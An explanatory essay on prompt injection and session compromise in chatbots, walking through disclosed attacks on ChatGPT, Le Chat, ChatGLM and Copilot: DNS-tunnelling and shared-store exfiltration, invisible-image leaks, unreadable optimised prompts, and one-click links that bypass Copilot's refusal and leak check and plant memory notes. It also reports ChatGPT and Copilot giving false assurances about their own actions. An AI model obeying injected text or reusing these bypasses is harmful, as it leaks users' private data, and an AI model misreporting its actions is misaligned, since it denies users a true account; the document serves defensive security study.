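# How one compromised input can expose a whole chatbot session, and what isolation would require

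## What a chat session contains and how one text can steer the rest

A chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini is an application that passes text between a person and a large language model, a program that extends a text by predicting what should come next. A session is one conversation between a user and a chatbot, including everything the model receives while answering, which is usually far more than the user types. People upload contracts and payslips, paste in articles and emails, and ask the chatbot to search the web. The company that runs the product also adds its own instructions. The model reads all of this as a single sequence of tokens (short words or parts of longer ones), called the context.

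Some of that text comes from strangers, and a stranger can write a passage that works on the model as an instruction. If the model follows it, the stranger can influence a conversation that may also contain the user's private documents. The programmer Simon Willison named this attack prompt injection in 2022. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) explains that he named it after SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. He distinguishes it from jailbreaking, in which the attacker directly tricks a model into saying something embarrassing or forbidden. In the cases relevant here, the user is the victim and often doesn't know that anyone else has contributed to the conversation.

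### How a product assembles the context

A language model keeps nothing from one reply to the next. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, each request to a model is "independent and stateless", and a conversation continues only because software sends the earlier messages again with the new one. A chat product therefore assembles a context for every reply. The provider's instructions typically come first. If the product has a memory feature, it also adds notes from earlier conversations. Claude's software inserts these before the user's first message, according to Anthropic's tutorial *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*. The conversation so far comes next: the user's messages and attached files, web pages and other tool results, and the model's own replies. The new message comes last.

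Developers can avoid resending earlier text by passing OpenAI a reference to the previous response, but the model still processes that text, and OpenAI bills every earlier input token again on each turn. Anthropic's *Context windows* describes the same cycle, in which each turn's input contains all previous history plus the current message, and the reply becomes part of the next turn's input. Current Claude models accept up to a million tokens, and a single request can include up to 600 images or PDF pages.

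A text that the user pastes in turn 2 is therefore part of the input in every later turn. When the model answers turn 20, it processes that text for the nineteenth time, together with whatever the user has added since.

Some chat applications, however, drop the oldest material when the context fills up, and the Claude software leaves out most of the model's earlier working notes (its "thinking"). Many products also use compaction, in which the model summarises the conversation and the summary replaces the original. Compaction may remove an injected instruction, but it may also preserve it, because the model reads the injected text when writing the summary.

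Text in the context does not always influence the replies, and an instruction given only once tends to lose its effect. *DIAL* (2026), a paper on steering the output of language models, tested a conversation of ten requests in which only the first told the model to work a certain concept into its replies. The model followed that instruction less in the later turns. Other instructions last longer. In *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems*, Wang (2026) planted four kinds of text in the small open model Llama-3.1-8B and checked the replies up to turn 10, after unrelated turns. Planted preferences and instructions still shaped the reply in all ten runs. A planted habit of style fell from nine runs to one, and the model rejected a planted false fact, a wrong capital of France, every time. In a longer test of twenty turns, though, planted falsehoods persisted in two Qwen coding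 models. Wang placed the text in the system prompt, which holds the provider's own instructions and which models are trained to give the most weight, so the same words in a pasted article might well lose their effect sooner.

The model's own replies can also carry an effect forward. *IHDec* (2026) took conversations in which user messages conflicted with the provider's instructions and replaced the model's earlier replies with ones free of the hostile content. The model then complied better with the provider's instructions in later turns. So once a model has followed an injected instruction, its reply stays in the history and can influence later turns in the same way, and deleting the injected text might not be enough to restore the session.

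### One session and its authors

Take a session of five turns. In turn 1 the user uploads a payslip and asks whether the tax deduction looks right. In turn 3 the user pastes an article from a website and asks for a summary. In turn 5 the user asks about a medical complaint. Turns 2 and 4 are short follow-up questions. When the model answers turn 5, its context holds roughly this:

| Item | Author | Who put it in the session | May its author direct the model? |
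|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's instructions | The provider | The provider | Yes |
| Saved memory notes | The model, in earlier sessions | The product | Only where a note records the user's own wishes |
| Payslip (turn 1) | The employer's payroll office | The user | No |
| Article (turn 3) | A stranger | The user | No |
| Medical question (turn 5) and the other typed messages | The user | The user | Yes |
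| Earlier replies | The model | The product | No |

The user is the only person present, but Anthropic's tutorial reminds its readers that they are "not the only author filling" the context. Text is trusted if its author is entitled to direct the model, which here means the provider or the user, and untrusted if someone else may have written it, whoever placed it in the session. The payslip is therefore untrusted too, even though nobody expects an attack from a payroll office, because the payroll office is not entitled to tell the model how to answer a medical question.

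The article is harder to classify. The user pasted it into a message, so the software gives the whole message the user's role tag, even though someone else wrote the article. The user wanted a summary, and pasting a text does not mean endorsing everything in it, just as reading a letter aloud does not commit the reader to its demands.

### Obeying, using and leaking

Suppose the article contains a passage aimed at the model, perhaps in lettering a human reader would not notice. Three different things can then go wrong, and people often call all of them "prompt injection".

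The model may obey the passage. This is prompt injection in the strict sense, meaning untrusted text that the model obeys as an instruction. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) defines it similarly, as a third party, neither the user nor the AI, misleading the model through the conversation context. The effect can be limited to one bad summary, but if the injected text goes on to steer the model's later behaviour, the result is session compromise.

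Researchers have produced that state in commercial products. In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) sent calendar invitations with hostile titles to their own test accounts and then asked Google's Gemini assistant about upcoming events. Gemini listed the events. In several demonstrations, it acted on the hostile title only after the user's next message, such as a word of thanks. The researchers call this short-term context poisoning. Google responded by adding extra confirmations for sensitive actions, handling links more strictly, and using classifiers that look for injected text.

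Wang, Jha and Lin (2026), in *Confused ChatGPT*, found a similar delay with ChatGPT Apps, third-party programs that run inside a ChatGPT conversation. They built a malicious sightseeing app and a harmless hotel app. The sightseeing app wrote a false travel plan into the shared context while it answered an ordinary question about Tokyo. When the user later asked for hotels, the model sent the hotel app to search in Osaka. The attack worked on all six ChatGPT models they tried in May 2026, although one needed different wording. Neither study measured how many turns the planted instruction lasts, but both show that the damage can appear on a turn when the attacker is inactive.

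A second kind of failure is cross-content leakage, the use of one item in a session to reveal or misuse another. In the example, the article might cause the model to include the user's salary in a reply or to slant its medical advice towards a product. The order of the items does not prevent this. The payslip came before the article and the medical question came after it, but an instruction in the article in turn 3 can affect how the model handles both because the model reads all three together in turn 5.

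The chatbot is useful partly because it can connect items in a session, so forbidding every connection would be a mistake. For example, a user may reasonably ask whether they can afford a treatment on the salary in the payslip. A connection is improper when a stranger's text prompted it.

Data may also leave the session. If a reply repeats the user's salary only to the user, the attacker learns nothing. To get the data, the attacker needs an outbound channel, which is any path from the session to a third party. It can be an email tool, a request to a web server or even the loading of an image. Sending session data to an attacker through such a channel is called exfiltration.

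Two examples from OpenAI show that these events can happen separately or together. In one, a hidden instruction in an apartment listing gets the model to recommend that apartment whatever the user asked for. The model obeys the instruction but leaks no data. In the other, the user asks an AI agent (a model that can act through tools) to answer the night's email, and one of the emails leads it to find the user's bank statements and send them to the attacker. In that single run, the model obeys, misuses other items and leaks them.

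Many harms need no outbound channel. An injected article can make the assistant give a false summary of that article or of another document. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve it. The example shows how data can come to function as an instruction. In one of the Gemini demonstrations, the assistant urged the user to invest in a crowdfunding project and supplied a link. Nassi and colleagues point out that the same method could show a link to a page that collects passwords, and that people may trust a link from Google's assistant more than one in a text message. Such a link carries no data from the session, because the user types the password into the attacker's page.

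### The three conditions for exfiltration

For theft of data, Willison's 2025 essay names three capabilities that together make a system vulnerable, and he calls the combination the "lethal trifecta":

1. access to private data;
2. exposure to untrusted content;
3. a way to communicate externally that could carry the data out.

The third condition is easy to meet. According to Willison, almost any web request can send the data out, and so can a link whose address contains the data, if the user clicks it. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reduces the conditions to two. An attacker needs a source, meaning a way to influence the system, and a sink, meaning a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. OpenAI reports that the attacks it sees on ChatGPT most often try to take secret information from a conversation and send it to a third party. Most of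 these attacks that it knows of fail because the model refuses, but the model doesn't always refuse. One attack that outside researchers reported in 2025 worked in half of OpenAI's tests.

In the example session, the user meets the first condition in turn 1 and the second in turn 3, just by using the chatbot as intended. Whether the third is met depends on the product, which partly explains how vendors have repaired these flaws. Willison lists more than a dozen exfiltration attacks on commercial systems between 2023 and 2025, and says that vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by closing the outbound channel. This stops the theft, but the model remains just as likely to follow instructions in the next article.

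The essay *"Disregard that!" attacks* argues, against the trifecta, that untrusted content is enough for an attack by itself, and that private data and outbound channels only determine what sort of damage follows. That seems right for prompt injection in general, and Willison (2025) had already conceded much of it in *New prompt injection papers*, where he says the trifecta's one problem is that it covers only exfiltration. He prefers Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", published in October 2025. Under this rule, until someone can reliably detect injection, an agent should have no more than two of three properties within one session: it processes untrustworthy inputs, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate externally. A task that requires all three needs human supervision or a new session with a fresh context.

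Meta's rule treats the session as the unit of exposure, which fits how products assemble the context, but it does not guarantee safety. Willison objected that untrusted input plus the power to change things can do harm without any private data, and Meta changed its label for two-property combinations from "safe" to "lower risk". The three conditions of 2025 remain the useful test for the narrower question of how a payslip gets from a chat session to a stranger, because removing any one of them prevents the theft.

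### The confused deputy

Ordinary access control does not deal with this problem, which is much older than chatbots. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy tells a nearly true story about a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler, a program that translates other programs into runnable form, had permission to write in a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system confirmed that the compiler had permission to write there and let it overwrite the billing records.

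The compiler was acting as a deputy for two parties. Some of its authority came from its user and some from its own licence, and it had "no way to keep them apart". As a result, a user who could not touch the billing file directly could get the compiler to do it without any check failing.

In a chat session, the model is the deputy. It acts with the permissions of the user's account, which may cover every file in the conversation, the saved memories and any tools the user has connected. Whoever wrote the article has no account or permissions, but if the model follows instructions in the article, it does so with the user's permissions.

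Access controls between accounts determine whether a given account may see a given file, so they are good at stopping one customer from opening another customer's payslip. Here the payslip, the article and the medical question all belong to the same account, and so does every request the model makes based on them. The check passes each time, as it did for the compiler. A ChatGPT conversation has no internal partition like the one between apps on a phone. As Wang and colleagues note, Android runs each app under its own user ID and the system mediates between them, so two apps on one person's phone cannot simply read each other's data.

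Hardy's remedy was the capability, a token that both identifies a file and grants permission to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the debugging file, and the compiler would hold a separate one for its statistics and present the appropriate one each time. That works if the program keeps its two sources of authority distinct. David C argues that current models cannot do this, because they predict the next token from everything before it and make no inherent distinction between instructions and data. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy" and expects designers to be able to reduce the risk but not remove it. Wang, Jha and Lin add that an operating system can route a message between programs without acting on its content, whereas a model has to read a message to vet it, which exposes the model to whatever the message contains.

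If the model cannot tell whose authority it is using, the software around it can restrict that authority. David C repeats a simple rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. The rule is severe in this example. From turn 3 onwards, the model would have only the rights of an unknown web writer, who is not entitled to see the payslip. It would have to answer the medical question without the payslip, or in a separate context that had never held the article.

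## A pasted prompt that leaked the rest of a ChatGPT conversation

Websites, forums and social media posts offer ready-made prompts that promise better results from a chatbot, and many people paste them into new conversations. *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (Check Point Research, 2026), a security company's report of 30 March, describes one such prompt, a single message that poses as a productivity aid. Once the user had sent it, ChatGPT could pass material from every later turn to a stranger's server. Depending on the prompt's wording, that material could be the user's own messages, text from uploaded files, or the summaries and conclusions that ChatGPT wrote about them. The user saw ordinary answers and no warning.

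If the user with the payslip and the medical question had begun the conversation with a prompt like this, both would have come after it, and the attacker could have obtained either one or a sentence that combined them.

Private data and a stranger's text enter a session through normal use, so ChatGPT's protection rested largely on blocking the third condition for theft, a way to send data out. The obvious routes had safeguards. ChatGPT's web search does not let sensitive chat content leave in a crafted search query. GPTs, customised versions of ChatGPT that developers can publish, may send data to outside services, but ChatGPT first shows the user the destination and the data and asks for approval. ChatGPT can also write Python programs and run them in a container, an isolated Linux environment on OpenAI's side. OpenAI describes this environment as unable to make direct outbound network requests.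 Check Point's researchers tried to reach the internet from inside it and failed, but the leak they found went through this container.

### Why name lookups crossed the boundary

Computers on the internet find each other by numerical addresses, but people and programs mostly use names, which the Domain Name System (DNS) translates into addresses. A program that needs an address sends the name to a resolver, a server that looks up names for others. If the resolver doesn't have the answer, it passes the query along until it reaches a server responsible for that domain. The domain's owner controls that server and can record every query it receives.

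Whoever makes a DNS lookup can therefore send the domain's owner a small message in the name they look up. The reply returns by the same route and can also carry information. Security engineers have long called it DNS tunnelling when lookups are used to carry other data.

OpenAI's container could not open a connection to an attacker's server, but it could still look up domain names as part of its normal operation. It could send a query to the resolver, and the lookup system would carry that query to the outside world. Like the compiler in Hardy's story, the resolver has a permission that the requesting program lacks, and it uses that permission for any requester. The rule against direct connections held throughout, but to protect the conversation, it would have had to cover everything the container could cause other machines to send.

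ChatGPT requests approval before data leaves, but the warning appears only if the transfer is recognised. According to Check Point Research, the model operated on the assumption that the container could not send data out, so it did not treat the lookups as a transfer that it should resist or that needed the user's consent. The approval step therefore depended on the network restriction, and a gap in that restriction caused both protections to fail.

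The channel was narrow but ran in both directions. The researchers used it to send commands into the container and read the results, which gave them remote control of that Linux environment. The commands did not pass through the model, and the results never appeared in the conversation. The model's training and the product's output checks therefore had no effect on these commands, even if they might have stopped the same commands in the chat. Check Point's report describes control of the container in which ChatGPT ran code for the session, but not of OpenAI's wider systems.

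### The "personal doctor" demonstration

For their main demonstration, the researchers built a GPT that acted as a personal doctor. The hostile instructions were already in the GPT, so the user only had to open it rather than paste a prompt. The user uploaded a PDF of laboratory results that included the patient's name, then described some symptoms and asked for help interpreting the results. The GPT read the document and gave a medical assessment, as a user would expect.

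The researchers' server received the assessment and the patient's identity, which came from the PDF. No approval request appeared. The user then asked ChatGPT whether it had passed the file's contents to anyone. ChatGPT firmly denied it and said the file was only in secure internal storage.

That answer is no evidence either way. A model's account of its own actions is more text predicted from the context, which does not include a record of network traffic. At most, the context contains the code the model wrote and its output, in which a name lookup looks like a routine step. If the model treats the container as sealed, its answer will be that nothing left, for the same reason that it failed to ask for approval. The context also contains the attacker's text, which can include an instruction to conceal the transfer. Check Point does not say whether its GPT had such an instruction, but the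 user could not have distinguished a scripted denial from a mistaken one. Reliable evidence would have to come from outside the model, for instance from a log of lookups that left the container, which an ordinary user cannot access.

The demonstration also shows why an attacker might prefer the model's conclusions to the file. The PDF held test values and a name. The model's assessment combined those values with symptoms the user had typed, and stated in a few lines what they might mean. Someone who stole only the PDF would lack the symptoms and would still have to interpret the values. A short assessment is also easier to send through a channel that carries little data. The report mentions financial conclusions and contract summaries as other likely targets, where the model would already have found the valuable part of a long document. A safeguard that checked outgoing data for copies of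 the uploaded file would probably also miss a summary, because the wording is new.

GPTs complicate this further because the builder's text should be trusted for one purpose but not another. A builder may legitimately tell a GPT to behave like a doctor, and the user who opens it accepts that. But OpenAI does not give builders access to individual users' conversations with their GPTs, and the leak would have exposed those conversations to the builder. Labeling the whole text as either trusted or untrusted would therefore be wrong in one of the two cases.

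OpenAI finished deploying a fix on 20 February 2026, more than five weeks before the report appeared. It told Check Point that it had already identified the underlying problem internally. The Hacker News (2026), a security news site, reported no evidence of malicious use. The public record consists of demonstrations with no success rate, so it shows that the path worked, but not how often a prompt of this kind would have succeeded across users and conversations.

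### Whose instruction is a pasted prompt?

A pasted productivity prompt is harder to defend against than ordinary prompt injection because the user wants the model to follow it, even though a stranger wrote it. Someone who pastes an article usually wants the model only to read it. The pasted prompt also arrives under the user's role tag, and even a model that could tell pasted words from typed ones would have to account for the user's request to follow the pasted ones.

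Someone who wants better-organised answers has not consented to sending their medical history to a server. But the model cannot determine the limits of that consent from who sent the text. It would have to assess the effect of each instruction, which it did incorrectly in Check Point's case.

Check Point suggests that prompts claiming to unlock paid features for free could be an even better lure. Users who expect a hack also expect it to look strange, so long blocks of text and opaque fragments cause less suspicion. They may even take the strangeness as a sign that the trick is real.

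Two earlier demonstrations show how little users may know about the text they paste. The first, software engineer Roman Samoilenko's *New prompt injection attack on ChatGPT web version* (2023), used a website that altered whatever a visitor copied from it. When the visitor copied a harmless passage, the page's code added hostile instructions, and the visitor unknowingly pasted both into ChatGPT. Browsers let a page's code change what a copy command places on the clipboard, a feature that also has legitimate uses.

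The added text instructed ChatGPT to include a tiny invisible image in its reply, with data from the chat in the image's address. When the browser loaded the image, it sent the data to Samoilenko's server. In one test, the data was program code that ChatGPT had just corrected for the user. In another, the instructions covered all future replies, and when Samoilenko then asked about the tallest building in the world and the first US president, both questions reached the server. The instructions also included an order not to comment on the image.

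Samoilenko acknowledged that the same text sometimes failed, because ChatGPT's output varies from run to run. Success also depended on the topic of the earlier conversation, the phrasing of the user's next message, and the position of the hostile passage within the pasted text. It was fairly easy to get ChatGPT to send the user's previous prompts or code, but very difficult to get it to send passwords or access keys. He thought that material from much earlier in a conversation might be out of reach, though he had not tested this properly. If ChatGPT was responding slowly, the user might also notice the strange address while it was being written.

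Samoilenko advised users to check what they paste and agreed that this is their responsibility, but he thought that users are too easy to trick for that to be enough, and that OpenAI should not let ChatGPT reply with images of this kind. Willison (2023) described the attack on 14 April in a blog post with the same title as Samoilenko's paper. He later added that OpenAI had "finally started mitigating this" in December, so ChatGPT users had to rely mainly on their own attention for about eight months.

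### Prompts that a user cannot read

Looking over a pasted text helps only if the reader can understand it. In *Imprompter*, Fu, Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) produced hostile prompts that still worked on the model but looked like a jumble of word fragments, punctuation and characters from several languages. Willison (2024), in *This prompt can make an AI chatbot identify and extract personal details*, explains that this helps attackers because people are more likely to paste an obscure prompt from an online prompt marketplace if they can't see that it steals data. Strange text isn't necessarily hostile, though. Fu and colleagues note that other researchers have used automatic tuning to produce harmless prompts that look just as odd.

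The team started from an instruction in ordinary English and had a program replace it piece by piece. At each step the program computed which replacements would make the model more likely to produce the desired output, tried a number of them and kept the best. This requires the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so the team worked on models whose weights anyone can download, then tried the resulting prompts on commercial chatbots that probably ran similar models. Most of the searches took less than a day.

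The attack again aimed to make the model output an image request with data in its address, but here the model had to select the data itself. It was meant to include names, contact details, identity numbers and similar personal information, along with the subject of the conversation. To test the attack, the researchers took real conversations about job, visa and other applications from a public collection and replaced the blanked-out personal details with invented ones. They used 24 conversations to build the prompts and 25 others to test them. The test conversations contained an average of 7.4 pieces of personal information each.

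They tested two products, Le Chat from the French company Mistral and the Chinese chatbot ChatGLM. The table shows results for the personal-data attack, with a run on a downloaded Mistral model for comparison. The last two columns cover only replies that contained a working image request.

| System | Prompt | Replies with a working image request | Share of extracted terms that were personal data | Share of the personal data extracted |
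|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downloaded Mistral model | Unreadable | 100% | 79.8% | 47.0% |
| Le Chat | Unreadable | 100% | 70.4% | 41.2% |
| Le Chat | Plain English | 44% | 80.2% | 48.2% |
| ChatGLM | Unreadable | 92% | 34.7% | 63.0% |
| ChatGLM | Plain English | 40% | 89.1% | 48.1% |

The paper's summary reports a success rate of nearly 80% for the attack on Le Chat, but the table suggests that this figure is for the downloaded model. On Le Chat itself, the prompt triggered an image request every time. About 70% of the terms it extracted were personal data, and it captured about 41% of the personal data present, or roughly three pieces per conversation. The 70% figure somewhat understates the attacker's gain because it treats useful context, such as "applying for a US visa", as an error.

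The unreadable prompt hid the attack and was also more effective than the plain English version on Le Chat. The plain English prompt worked in fewer than half of the conversations there. Its extractions were slightly better when it did work, but over all the test conversations it would have captured only about a fifth of the personal data, compared with two fifths for the unreadable prompt. The sample is small, because daily limits on the two products meant the researchers ran each test conversation only once. A single conversation therefore shifts the rate of working requests by four percentage points.

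The results also depended on how closely the downloaded model resembled the product. On ChatGLM, a different unreadable prompt produced a request in 96% of conversations but extracted no useful personal data, because the chatbot kept returning a piece of the prompt itself. The researchers suspect the product ran a much larger and quite different model from the one they downloaded. When an attack failed, the chatbot mostly printed a plain list of keywords, which sends nothing to the attacker and might alert the user.

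The researchers also tried the prompt that worked on Le Chat on 98 general conversations, which mostly lacked personal data, and Le Chat still produced a working request in about 91% of them. Altered images can trigger the request too. On a small model that accepts images, each of six did so in more than 80% of tests, although the researchers found no commercial product that met their conditions for testing this variant.

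*Imprompter* collected what the user had already told the chatbot. Samoilenko's longer-lasting version and Check Point's prompt collected what the user said afterwards. Pasting unknown prompts only at the start of a conversation, or only at the end, would not protect a user against all three attacks.

Fu and colleagues told Mistral about the problem on 9 September 2024. Mistral rated it medium severity and four days later stopped Le Chat from displaying images from outside servers, which the researchers confirmed worked. They contacted the ChatGLM team on 18 September but got a reply only after several attempts, shortly before the paper appeared in October. The team said it had begun work on a fix. Like most such repairs, Mistral's blocked only a route for data to leave the chat. The researchers considered filtering out text that looks statistically unnatural, but doubted this would be reliable,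 since attackers can make hostile prompts look more natural and some honest prompts look unnatural.

### A shared service between accounts

In all of these attacks, the data went to a server on the open internet. Check Point's second report, *The Shared Clipboard Inside the Sandbox*, describes a leak that needed no such server. The data passed between the containers of two different ChatGPT accounts, which were the same kind of container as in the company's March report. OffSeq (2026), a site that tracks security threats, lists the second report under 8 September.

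The containers could not talk to each other directly. According to TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages*, OpenAI sent their requests for software through an internal package store, which keeps and distributes copies of software, so that they could install it without internet access. Containers could also attach notes to items in the store, and any container could read another's notes. Check Point called this a "shared clipboard". The researchers wrote a note from one account and read it from a different one moments later.

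An attacker still had to get text into the victim's session, for example by persuading the victim to paste a prompt or open a shared conversation. The text only had to contain an instruction for ChatGPT to check, during its next reply, the package store that held the actual task. ChatGPT carried out the task with the victim's permissions, wrote the result back to the store and answered the victim's own question as usual. In the demonstration, it fetched email data from the victim's connected Gmail account and delivered it to the attacker's session within a single turn. Even a user who read and understood the pasted text would have found no mention of the theft.

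medianet's *Sicherheitslücke in ChatGPT entdeckt* (2026), an Austrian news report, adds that the victim's only clue was a label beside the answer, which ChatGPT logged after the read had already taken place. OpenAI confirmed that it had taken the package store out of service. Check Point also says that the same internal service was behind the later compromise of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and that it had demonstrated the flaw before the activity that led to that incident.

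The finding suggests that private data may not be safe in a container just because the container has no internet access. The attacker needed no server because a second ChatGPT account could collect the result. Account checks did not stop the attack because the request to Gmail came from the victim's own session. The data then passed to the attacker through the package store, where every container was allowed to read every note.

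OpenAI had enforced the separation of containers without relying on the model's judgement, as isolation requires. In both of Check Point's cases, the weakness was in a service the containers needed, one for looking up names and the other for installing packages. Each service could also carry messages that nobody had intended it to carry. A list of permitted services is therefore not enough to define the boundary. The designer also has to specify what information may pass through each service, in which direction, and who can read it at the other end.

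Check Point calls a model in this position a "coerced insider" because it has legitimate access and an attacker only needs to get it to follow untrusted text. Perfectly separated containers would have kept the stolen email from reaching the attacker through the package store, but ChatGPT would still have opened the mailbox on a stranger's instructions, because the instructions and the permission to read the mail were both inside the victim's own session.

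## Links that wrote the first message in Microsoft Copilot

A stranger can also write a user's first message through a link. A web address can include named values, called parameters, after a question mark, and the page reads them when it loads. Search engines use a parameter for the search terms. Several chatbots accept one that contains a prompt, which the page puts in the input box. Microsoft (2026) lists Copilot, ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity and Grok among the assistants with such a parameter.

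The feature has legitimate uses. *Three Vulnerabilities, One Click* (Luz, 2026) mentions shortcuts and integrations that prepare a prompt for the user to review and send. Some products have instead sent the message as soon as the page loaded.

An attacker can write a message into a Copilot link. When someone clicks the link, Copilot opens in that person's account and submits the message under the user's role tag, with access to whatever the user's own messages can reach. Unlike an injected article, which enters the session as material to summarise, the link's text enters as the request itself. Training a model to rank its user's messages above web pages doesn't help here, because the attacker's text is ranked as a user message.

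Cross-site request forgery is an older form of this problem, in which one site makes a visitor's browser send a command to another site where the visitor is logged in. Sites usually defend against it by accepting a command only if it includes a secret value supplied by their own pages. That defence is hard to apply to prompt links, because they are meant to let other sites write the text.

Companies already use these links to promote themselves. Over 60 days, Microsoft's security researchers found 50 different prompts in email traffic that tried to influence an assistant's memory. The prompts came from 31 companies, in fields including health and finance, and usually sat behind a button offering to summarise a page with AI. The prompt asked for a summary and also told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. Microsoft traced the practice to ready-made tools for website owners,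 and says that every case involved real businesses, "not hackers or scammers". It did not count how many assistants saved the note, and reports that the effect varied between products and over time. Blocking outbound channels would not affect this scheme, because it works by changing the assistant's memory.

### Reprompt

*Reprompt*, a January 2026 report by the data security company Varonis, shows how a link of this kind could steal data through Copilot Personal, the consumer version of Microsoft's assistant. The link led to Microsoft's real Copilot site, and a single click opened Copilot in the victim's account and ran the prompt.

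The researchers still needed a way to get the user's data out, so they had Copilot fetch web addresses that contained the data and pointed to their own server. Microsoft had two safeguards against this. Copilot usually would not fetch an address without a good reason, and it could remove sensitive data from an address before fetching it.

The refusal depended on the model's judgement of the request, so the researchers presented the fetch as a step in a puzzle that the user wanted help with. Copilot removed sensitive data only from the first request, so they told it to perform every action twice. In a test with an invented secret phrase, Copilot removed the phrase from the first request but sent it intact in the second. Varonis suspects that Microsoft limited the check for speed.

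With these two steps, an attacker could take only one item, and anyone who read the link could see which one. The researchers removed both limits by having Copilot take further instructions from their server. Each page Copilot fetched contained a request for another piece of information and the next address to contact. The server collected the user's name, local time and location, then what Copilot had learned about the user, then a summary of the last conversation. An attacker could also adapt the requests to the answers, for example by requesting more information after learning where the victim worked.

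The opening text therefore showed that Copilot would contact an outside server, but not what instructions the server would send back. The same was true of Check Point's attack through the package store. The later instructions arrived as web content, which a well-trained model should treat with suspicion, but the first message, which appeared to come from the user, had told Copilot to follow them. The link thus gave the user's authority both to the attacker's first message and to pages the attacker could write afterwards.

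Ars Technica's *A single click mounted a covert, multistage attack against Copilot* (2026) reports that the researchers took the target's name, location and details of specific events from the Copilot chat history. Varonis suggests that an attacker could also ask which files the user had opened that day. It says there was no limit to the amount or type of data, which is an overstatement because the attacker could get only what Copilot Personal could reach. Still, many people's past conversations alone would include a good deal about their health and money.

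Closing the tab did not stop the theft. Varonis attributes this to the login session, which remained valid after the chat closed. Another reason is that Copilot fetched the pages itself. Once the browser had delivered Reprompt's first message, Copilot and the attacker's server could continue the attack without it. In Samoilenko's 2023 attack, the victim's browser sent the data by loading an image, so the page had to be open.

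Varonis reported the flaw to Microsoft on 31 August 2025, and Microsoft distributed a fix on 13 January 2026, according to Red Hot Cyber, a security news site. Varonis gives no severity score and describes no criminal use. Microsoft told SecurityWeek (*New ‘Reprompt’ Attack Silently Siphons Microsoft Copilot Data*) that it had rolled out protections for this scenario and was adding others against similar techniques. The attack did not affect Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version for businesses.

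### CoSnitch

By then Varonis had already reported another one-click attack on Copilot Personal. *CoSnitch* (2026) describes a link with two parameters. One held the prompt, but on its own it only filled the input box, and the user still had to press Enter. The other, which Microsoft had not documented, submitted the prompt when the page loaded. In the Reprompt report, the first parameter alone was enough to submit the prompt. Varonis doesn't explain the difference, but Microsoft may have changed the behaviour between the two investigations.

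The researchers learned of the undocumented parameter by questioning Copilot. They asked why a prompt could not run without the user, and followed each refusal with another question about how the page worked. Copilot eventually named the parameter in a reply claiming that protections had disabled it. The researchers built the link anyway, and the prompt ran. Only this test showed that the parameter existed and that Copilot's assurance about it was false. ChatGPT's denial in Check Point's medical demonstration was equally unreliable.

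CoSnitch also reached much more data. Copilot users can connect services such as Gmail, Google Drive, Google Calendar and OneDrive through OAuth, which lets one service act in a person's account at another without holding the password. Copilot can then read the full text of messages, and in one test it retrieved an email with a password in it. It then put what it had found into a web address and fetched that address, much as in Reprompt. The researchers encoded the data first, which helps it get past filters that look for passwords and keys.

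Varonis points out that neither Gmail nor OAuth was at fault. The user had allowed Copilot to read their mail, assuming that they would be the one asking. Copilot treated any message sent in the user's name as a request from the user.

A link could therefore expose things the user had never brought into a chat. Suppose the user in the payslip example had never uploaded the payslip, but the payroll office had emailed it. An attacker using Reprompt could have obtained it only if Copilot had some other access to it. If the user had connected their mailbox, an attacker using CoSnitch could have had Copilot search for it there. Much of a mailbox's content also comes from other people, who had no say in whether to connect it.

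The report describes a separate route into Copilot's memory that did not need the special link. The user asked Copilot to summarise a web page containing hidden instructions to save a note. Copilot saved the note and returned a normal summary. The note could then affect later sessions that did not include the page, as can happen in other products with saved memories. In one demonstration, the researchers used a planted note to make Copilot tell the user that a known software flaw posed no risk.

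According to Varonis, notes in Copilot's memory did not expire, and they remained even after a password change and the end of all login sessions. To remove a note, the user had to find it in the settings and delete it. The attacker did not need to keep a server running, because the note worked without further contact. Companies with "summarise" buttons aim for the same result but put the instruction in the link, where it becomes part of the user's message.

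Varonis reported CoSnitch in December 2025, and Microsoft released patches on 18 August 2026. An alert from Sri Lanka's computer emergency team (Sri Lanka CERT), *Microsoft Copilot Personal One-Click Data Exfiltration Vulnerability (CoSnitch)*, gives CoSnitch's number in the public catalogue of software flaws as CVE-2026-24301. Microsoft's advisory for that number rates the flaw critical and scores it 8.8 out of 10 on CVSS, the common severity scale. The score assumes that an attacker could alter data and disrupt the service as well as read data. An equally exploitable flaw that only exposed data would score 6.5.

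According to the advisory, nobody had exploited the flaw, and Varonis saw no evidence of attacks. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because Varonis also says that the fetches look like Copilot's ordinary traffic and that a change to memory leaves no log entry for security tools to find. Microsoft credits two people besides the Varonis researcher, so others may have known of the flaw before the patch.

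The problem extends beyond the consumer product and beyond Microsoft. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes a one-click attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that could take emails, meeting details and company files. The attack combined a prompt in a link with two older kinds of web flaw. Mascellino's *Researchers Uncover RovoBlast Vulnerability in Atlassian AI Assistant* (August 2026) reports that a single crafted link could make the assistant from Atlassian, a software company, leak company data. Atlassian has fixed the vulnerability.

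### Pressing send, reading the text and checking every request

Microsoft could require the user to press send, show all of the text that the link supplied, and apply the leak check to every request. Each change would address a different part of the attacks.

| Weakness | User must press send | Full text shown | Leak check on every request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link runs a prompt at once (Reprompt, CoSnitch) | Closed | Open, because the text has already run | Open |
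| Leak check covers only the first request (Reprompt) | Open | Open | Closed |
| Server supplies later instructions (Reprompt) | Open once the user has sent the first message | Open, because the later text is not in the link | Open, but less data may get out |
| Prompt can search connected accounts (CoSnitch) | Open once the user has sent the prompt | Open if the user overlooks or misreads the request | Open, but less data may get out |
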